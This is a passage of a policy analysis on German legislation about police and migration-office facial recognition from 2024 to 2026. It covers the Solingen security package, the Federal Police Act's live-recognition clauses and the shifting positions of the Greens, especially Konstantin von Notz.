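D64 (2024), a digital policy association close to the SPD, explained why the two are hard to separate. Holiday photos on social media often show strangers in the background. If police search all such photos for faces, every phone effectively becomes a surveillance camera, and the search reveals where people were and with whom. This objection seems right to the extent that police search widely, and how widely they can search depends on how they obtain the pictures.

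PimEyes is fast because it has collected and processed pictures in advance. Police who want to search the whole internet need a similar collection, either their own or a company's, and Article 5 prohibits building one by indiscriminate scraping. Without such a collection, they must choose particular sites for each case and process only those. That is easier to reconcile with the Act, but it might not have found Klette, because investigators would have had to think of searching the pages of Berlin dance groups.

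### The security package after Solingen

On 23 August 2024 an Islamist attacker stabbed three people to death at a festival in Solingen. Six days later the government agreed on a "security package", which included the internet comparison. The SPD, Greens and FDP introduced it in the Bundestag as two bills, one on internal security and asylum and one on counter-terrorism. The first reading was on 12 September.

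Criticism came from both sides. The federal data protection commissioner, Specht-Riemenschneider (2024), told the interior committee in *Stellungnahme* that parts of the bills did not seem to meet constitutional requirements. The Chaos Computer Club said in heise online's *Facial recognition* that the plan clearly contradicted the coalition agreement and the AI Act's ban on scraping. But Jochen Kopelke of the police union GdP had expected more powers, above all the storage of IP addresses.

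After a hearing with 13 experts, the coalition rewrote the clauses. The interior committee's report of 16 October, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, contains the amended text. It creates two quite different powers:

| | Migration office, under the asylum bill | Police and prosecutors, under the counter-terrorism bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they may search for | Asylum seekers without a valid passport | Suspects, some victims, and people who pose a serious threat |
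| What they may compare | Photographs | Faces and voices |
| Condition | No milder way to establish identity or nationality | Especially serious crime or danger, and other methods hopeless or much harder |
| Court order | Not required | Required; in urgent cases a court must confirm within three days |

Both bills limit the comparison to material that anyone can see, even if they have to register or pay first. They exclude private groups, messenger chats and anything recorded in real time. Before either power could be used, the government had to consult the data protection commissioner and then issue a regulation on the technical procedure. Independent researchers were to evaluate both powers over three years.

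For criminal investigations, the coalition narrowed the eligible crimes to those for which German law allows secret online searches, such as murder and forming a terrorist group. It also removed witnesses from the people police could search for, but kept victims unless their own interests outweighed the reasons for the search. The preventive powers were somewhat broader. For example, the Federal Police could search for someone who had not yet committed a crime but seemed likely to endanger lives by smuggling people or sabotaging a railway.

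The coalition added a resolution asking the government to exclude software that builds its databases by indiscriminate scraping, and to allow comparisons only with sites directly connected to the investigation. These limits are strict, but a resolution does not bind the government as a statute does. The small party BSW objected that the Bundestag was giving the government a blank cheque for the technical rules, and that the coalition could not count on governing again. A future government would not be bound by the restriction to particular sites, though it would still be bound by the ban in Article 5.

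### The votes of October 2024

Von Notz was one of five Green rapporteurs on the package. According to the FDP, he and his counterparts Dirk Wiese of the SPD and Konstantin Kuhle of the FDP announced the timetable for the amended bills. The committee would vote on Wednesday and the Bundestag in the same week, so that the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, could deal with them on 18 October. Von Notz spoke in the final debate that day, according to the contents list of the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 20/195*. The Green group supported both bills in committee, but the committee report lists only the groups' votes, not von Notz's own.

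In committee, the far-right AfD voted with the coalition for the counter-terrorism bill, while the CDU/CSU, the Left and the BSW voted against it. The CDU/CSU thought the package was too weak and the requirement of a regulation too slow. The Bundestag passed the bill and adopted the resolution on 18 October, according to its *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024).

On the same day, the Bundesrat refused its consent. Its decision, *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024), gives no reasons, but the Bayerische Staatsregierung dismissed the package as a watered-down minimal compromise, and the FDP's *Wir lassen weitere Schritte folgen* (2024) blamed the states led by the CDU/CSU. Conservatives who wanted more had therefore blocked the new police powers. The coalition broke up less than three weeks later, and the powers never took effect.

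The asylum bill did not need the Bundesrat's consent, and the chamber let it pass. The migration office could now compare asylum seekers' photographs with images on the internet without any suspicion of a crime or a court order. The law requires the office to inform asylum seekers beforehand and have staff check each match by eye. Any remaining doubt must not count against the asylum seeker, and the office may not use the data for other purposes.

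### The charge of inconsistency

Before the hearing, Digitale Gesellschaft (2024) reminded the coalition in an open letter of its two commitments and demanded that it pursue a ban consistently. Some of the critics' best evidence comes from the Greens themselves. In August Marcel Emmerich, who later became another rapporteur, had said that the party rejected automated facial recognition because it massively curtailed fundamental rights. In *Persönliche Erklärung*, a statement on the vote, Beate Müller-Gemmeke (2024), who had signed the 2020 motion, called the new powers highly problematic for civil rights but said she would vote for the counter-terrorism bill "against my personal conviction".

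The Greens defended the compromise in committee, although they said they were unhappy with the rushed procedure and that too much about the Solingen attack was still unclear to draw concrete conclusions from it. They said the CDU/CSU wanted to use AI to search the internet indiscriminately, which the Greens considered obviously unconstitutional, while the coalition had restricted the cases in which police could use the power. They argued that nobody would benefit from powers that a court was bound to strike down.

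Other members of the Bundestag pointed to the higher threshold and to the data protection commissioner's role. *Persönliche Erklärung zum Sicherheitspaket*, a joint declaration published by the Green member Khan, says that police may use the technology only if there are no data protection concerns. This overstates the safeguard, because the bill required the government to hear the commissioner before issuing the regulation but gave the commissioner no veto.

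The amendments made the police power that the Greens supported in October much narrower than Faeser's original plan, mainly by limiting whom the police may look for. To find one suspect, however, the software still has to process the faces of many innocent people, and von Notz had argued in August that those people keep their rights. The resolution would have reduced the number of innocent people affected, but it would not have solved the problem.

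The compromise is easier to reconcile with von Notz's own statements than with Emmerich's. He had raised constitutional questions about the plan, which a court order and a higher threshold partly address. The compromise is harder to reconcile with the coalition agreement. A search for a murder suspect is arguably an investigation and not surveillance, but this argument does not work for asylum seekers whom nobody suspects of anything. The Greens did not mention the migration office's new power in their committee statement, although it was the one more likely to become law.

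### Back to the stations

By December 2024 the coalition had collapsed, an election was coming, and the CDU again wanted facial recognition at railway stations. Its general secretary, Carsten Linnemann, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the party would make stations safe with AI. Von Notz replied in the same newspaper that such "law-and-order populism" would certainly not bring Germany more security. The exchange took place no later than 13 December, when Trautmann quoted both men in the Austrian newspaper Kurier.

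His reply, as quoted there, contains no legal argument or figures. But the proposal was no longer confined to the CDU. The day before, Hesse's parliament had held the third reading of a police law that would make Hesse the first German state to provide for AI cameras with facial recognition. The CDU had drafted the law with the SPD, whose co-leader had recommended a European ban in 2020.

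## The 2026 Federal Police Act and the return of live facial recognition

In summer 2025, under its new police law, Hesse became the first German state to use live facial recognition regularly, around Frankfurt's railway station. Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026) called this a breach in the dam in *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, a motion by the Left for a nationwide ban.

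The board members of an advice centre are suing over the Frankfurt cameras in the city's administrative court. Its judges will have to assess a system in actual police use, whereas the Südkreuz trial searched only for volunteers. If the judges consider Hesse's police law unconstitutional, they must refer the question to the Constitutional Court because they cannot set the law aside themselves. A ruling would not directly bind the Federal Police, whose power to use live recognition comes from a separate federal law.

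### How live recognition entered the Act

The existing Federal Police Act dates largely from 1994. Attempts to replace it failed in the Bundesrat in 2021 and again in 2024, when the coalition collapsed, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. The CDU/CSU and SPD, by then governing together, tried again with a bill that the Bundestag referred to its committees in December 2025.

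That bill did not include live recognition. The two governing parties added it through an amendment, which the interior committee adopted on 8 July 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026). The Greens complained that the coalition had presented the long amendment too late for proper scrutiny. They had a point, because the committee had heard its six experts in January, before the clause was added.

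When the Bundestag voted on 10 July, the bill fell short of the majority it needed, which was more than half of all members, not just of those voting. The SPD-Fraktion's *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub* (2026), a press release from the same day, nonetheless celebrated the reform as passed, and taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) also reported it as decided. Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reports that the Bundestag repeated the final vote on 25 September, by roll call and without a debate. The bill then got its majority, according to ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026), and the Bundesrat approved it too, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

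These votes did not start any live searches, because a federal law takes effect only after the president has signed it and the government has published it. The Federal Police then need a suitable system and an order for each search.

### Section 31a: behaviour and objects

The amendment contained two separate powers. Section 31a lets the Federal Police use software to look for patterns in their video. The software may recognise movements or locations that suggest a crime or someone in need of help, and objects that look like weapons. The committee report mentions punches, people spraying graffiti on trains, people who have fallen onto the tracks and people riding on train roofs.

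When the software reports such a pattern, officers must check immediately whether there is a danger. If there is, they may let the software mark the person and follow them through the available video feeds. Section 31a requires neither a court order nor a time limit, so the software could run permanently.

When recognising these patterns, the police may not process biometric data that could identify anyone. The ban does not expressly mention the tracking that may follow, which leaves some doubt about whether the software could track someone by their face.

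### Section 31b: live identification

Section 31b allows live facial recognition, which the Act calls "biometric detection in real time". The police put templates and photographs of the people they are looking for in a separate file, and software compares them with the faces on the ordinary cameras. The file may contain only:

1. people responsible for an urgent danger to someone's life, or to the existence or security of the federation or a state;
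2. people who, according to specific facts, are likely to commit a terrorist offence within a foreseeable period;
3. particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
4. particular missing people who seem to be in urgent danger of death or serious harm to their health.

The list does not include suspects in past crimes, although Article 5 of the AI Act would have allowed live searches for some of them. The police therefore may not scan a station for a fugitive murderer unless he also poses one of the listed dangers. The system Middelberg defended in 2020 would have been used to find serious offenders in general.

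The list may be wider than Article 5 in one respect. Article 5 mentions terrorist attacks and threats to life or physical safety, but not threats to the security of the state as such. Sabotage could threaten the state without endangering anyone's life. The government could reply that the AI Act does not apply to national security, an exemption that Vogtschmidt and colleagues also describe.

A senior official, such as the president of a Federal Police directorate, must apply to a local court for an order to search. The application must describe the person, the pictures and their origin, the place and duration of the search, and the product the police want to use. In an emergency, the same officials can order the search themselves but must apply to the court within 24 hours. If the court does not confirm the order within 24 hours, it lapses and the police must delete the data.

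An order lasts at most 72 hours. The court can extend it by up to 72 hours at a time as long as the conditions persist, and the Act sets no maximum number of extensions.

The facial recognition software may access only live images, so police cannot use it to search stored video for where someone was yesterday. They also may not link their file of people they are looking for to other databases. Officers therefore learn from an alert that a person in the file is at a certain station and why police are looking for that person, but not the person's name.

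Two officers trained in the risks of AI must separately check each match. If delay would be dangerous, one officer is enough. Because most of the permitted searches concern urgent dangers, this exception could become common. The Südkreuz trial did not test whether officers recognise false matches, so the value of the second check is unknown. If the officers reject a match, the police may not store the data from it.

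The Federal Police must run the comparison themselves, may not share the data with third parties or other countries, and may use only systems from providers in EU or Schengen-associated states. Within three months of each court decision, they must report the application and its outcome to the data protection commissioner and the authority that supervises the AI market. They must also notify the target and log the number of false positives. The interior ministry must report to the Bundestag on the use of both powers, and the Bundestag will publish these reports.

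The Act also requires the Federal Police, together with a scientific institution, to evaluate how well the powers in sections 31a and 31b work and how they affect people's use of their rights. In 2020 von Notz and his colleagues demanded an independent study of such effects. The evaluation only partly meets that demand, because the police will help assess their own powers. The evaluation period also begins two years after the first system starts. Researchers would need comparable data from before the system started to find out whether people have changed their behaviour, and the Act does not require anyone to collect them.

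### The case for the power and the objections

Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt presented the Act as a cornerstone of Germany's security and promised the Federal Police up-to-date powers, the most modern technology and absolute trust (*Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). The CDU/CSU argued in committee that live recognition was subject to strict conditions and that police would store biometric data only after a match. The SPD pointed to the limits on time and place and to the role of the courts. It wanted police to use the technology mainly to find missing or abducted people and to prevent killings and terrorist attacks.

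The coalition also passed a committee resolution on station security, which cites more than 5,600 violent crimes at stations and on trains in 2025. Section 31a might help officers respond to some of these, but Section 31b has little to do with most of them because police may not use it to look for ordinary thieves or people who start fights. The case for live identification therefore rests on rare emergencies when finding one person quickly could save lives. This is a better argument than the one ministers made for permanent scanning, because the possible benefit of each search is large and the file is small.

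A small file would also reduce errors. At Südkreuz, the OR mode wrongly flagged 0.34 per cent of passers-by when the software was looking for 201 people. At a station with 106,000 passengers a day, that rate would produce about 1,080 false alerts in 72 hours. If the risk of a false match is proportional to the size of the file, a search for one person would lead to about five. A poor photograph could raise that number, but officers could still check every alert.

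But to find that person, the software would have to measure about 318,000 faces in those three days, a figure that counts people again each time they pass. The CDU/CSU's assurance about storage does not answer this objection, because under the Constitutional Court's number-plate ruling, capturing the data already restricts people's rights. The restriction remains, although the short duration and serious danger can help justify it.

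In committee, the Greens said that live recognition could reduce anonymity in public by deterring people from behaving as they otherwise would. The limits on time and place may do little to prevent this, because the police will search covertly. They have to inform the target afterwards, but not the other people they scanned. A traveller who worries about facial recognition can't tell which cameras are using it and might avoid a station where no search is taking place, though nobody knows how many people would react like this.

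The list of targets could also grow. A later majority could amend section 31b to add suspects in serious crimes, which Article 5 of the EU's AI Act would allow, but adding shoplifters would require the EU to change that law. The CDU/CSU hopes the Federal Police Act will guide the states' police laws, so similar powers may also spread to state forces.

The police will probably want the software ready before an emergency, because installing it after an abduction would take too long. The equipment would then remain in place between searches, and the ban on searching stored video would be a legal limit that the Bundestag could lift. The ban also applies only to the live system, so it does not stop police from searching recordings with other software under other laws, as they have done for years.

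### What the Greens rejected and accepted

Two papers submitted by the whole Green group set out von Notz's position in July 2026. He was the first of ten members who signed *Rechtsstaat stärken, Grundrechte schützen* (von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2026), a motion on modern police work, and the third of seven who signed *Entschließungsantrag* (Mihalic, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), a proposed resolution on the Federal Police Act.

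The papers contain the same demand that the government rule out AI-based biometric identification in publicly accessible places, both in real time and retrospectively. In 2020 von Notz and his Green colleagues had proposed banning recognition "without specific grounds", which left room for targeted searches. The new demand omits those words and includes retrospective identification, so it is a complete ban on identifying people through cameras in public places.

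The Greens gave two reasons in both papers: serious constitutional doubts, and a disproportionate restriction of people's rights in public. Neither paper discusses the safeguards in section 31b, and in committee the Greens said only that serious intrusions remained possible despite them. They also saw a conflict with the AI Act but did not say which part of the clause caused it. Above all, they did not explain why a judge should be unable to allow a three-day search for an abducted child, which is the most difficult case for a complete ban. They could have argued that even rare searches require equipment that invites wider use, but they did not do so in either paper.

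It is also unclear how far the ban on retrospective identification would go. The Greens describe the banned technology as "intelligent video surveillance". This would cover software that searches hours of footage, such as the software Hamburg's police used after the G20 riots. It might not cover the much more common practice of an officer comparing a single picture of an unknown suspect with police files.

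The Greens were more open to pattern recognition, which they wrote could help police notice a mass panic or a fight. But they first wanted independent researchers to test at crime hotspots whether the benefit justified the intrusion. They objected to section 31a mainly because the coalition wanted to introduce the technology first and evaluate it later.

Von Notz and colleagues also accepted automated analysis of police data within limits. They wanted the police to keep control of the data, avoid companies like Palantir and not merge their files into a "super database". To find out whether this is possible, the Greens proposed regulated test environments in which police, data protection authorities, researchers and manufacturers would try out the software before the Bundestag legislated.

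The Greens did not oppose the police reform as a whole. They called it long overdue and wanted to let the Federal Police itself investigate certain serious crimes, such as robbery. In committee they voted against the Act but for the coalition's resolution on station security.

### The Left's motion for a ban

The Left had already proposed a ban in March 2026. The AI Act allows stricter national rules, and Vogtschmidt and colleagues wanted the government to use this option to ban all remote biometric identification in public places. The ban would also have covered software that sorts people by biometric features or tries to recognise their emotions. At EU level, they asked for a moratorium on live and retrospective recognition.

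The Greens supported this motion when the committees voted on 10 June. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), they cited the deep intrusion on freedom, the chilling effect, the potential for discrimination and the doubtful benefit to the police. They wanted to write the ban into the German law implementing the AI Act. The CDU/CSU and SPD voted against the motion, and the AfD abstained. The report records votes only by parliamentary group.

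The SPD said the government's bill to implement the AI Act already met the motion's central aims. But according to the Left's motion, the version approved by the cabinet contained no limits on remote biometric identification. Four weeks later the SPD helped put live recognition into the Federal Police Act, so it did not share the motion's main aim.

### The 2026 bills on internet comparison

The Greens and the Left disagreed more about searching the internet. On 29 April 2026 the government presented several bills to revive the biometric internet searches that the Bundesrat had blocked in 2024. The bills would also let police analyse data automatically and train AI systems on personal data. By July the bills had reached the Bundestag, and both parties responded with motions that month. Von Notz and colleagues reported that the data protection commissioner considered the plans incompatible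 with higher-ranking law.

Bünger, Vogtschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Nein zu biometrischen Massenerkennungssystemen*, rejected the power altogether. They feared that it would become a standard police tool, because the bills would allow a search whenever one was necessary to clarify the facts of a case. They also wanted to ban private companies from using facial recognition in public places.

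The legal dispute is about whether such a search needs a face database of the kind that Article 5 prohibits. According to an expert opinion that AlgorithmWatch commissioned in 2025, police can't search the internet for a face without a database. The Greens took this to mean that it is technically impossible, while the Left called it impracticable. The difference matters because a search of a few selected sites might still be possible.

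According to Vogtschmidt and colleagues, the Bundestag's research service largely confirmed the technical assessment in January 2026 but pointed out gaps in the ban. The ban covers faces but not voices, and it does not apply if police build the database for a targeted investigation or without AI. However, the exception for targeted investigations would hardly justify a permanent collection of everyone's pictures.

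The Greens also objected to a clause in the interior ministry's draft that would let authorities have the comparison done outside Europe. They feared that police would use the clause to hire PimEyes or Clearview AI, whose business practices the Greens considered incompatible with European law.

Still, von Notz and colleagues wrote that searching the internet for individual suspects could be an important tool against the most serious crimes. They would allow it only for especially serious crimes, with a court order and without a prohibited database. They preferred software that the authorities had developed themselves and suggested limiting searches to certain parts of the internet. The Greens could support the power if searching selected sites works, but their conditions amount to a ban if police can't search without a prohibited database.

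Most of these conditions resemble the 2024 compromise, but in 2024 the coalition left the technical procedure to a later regulation. In 2026 the Greens wanted to establish first whether a lawful procedure existed, which is more cautious and answers the earlier criticism about a blank cheque.

Von Notz and his colleagues changed their position more clearly on asylum seekers. The motion's last demand was to abolish the migration office's power to compare asylum seekers' photographs with pictures on the internet. They criticised the government's plan to remove safeguards from this power, but also objected that the searches served only to establish identity, not to solve a crime. That had been equally true in October 2024, when the Green group supported the power in committee. They also wrote that the Bundesrat had rejected the laws in the 2024 package, but it had blocked only the one with the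 new police powers.
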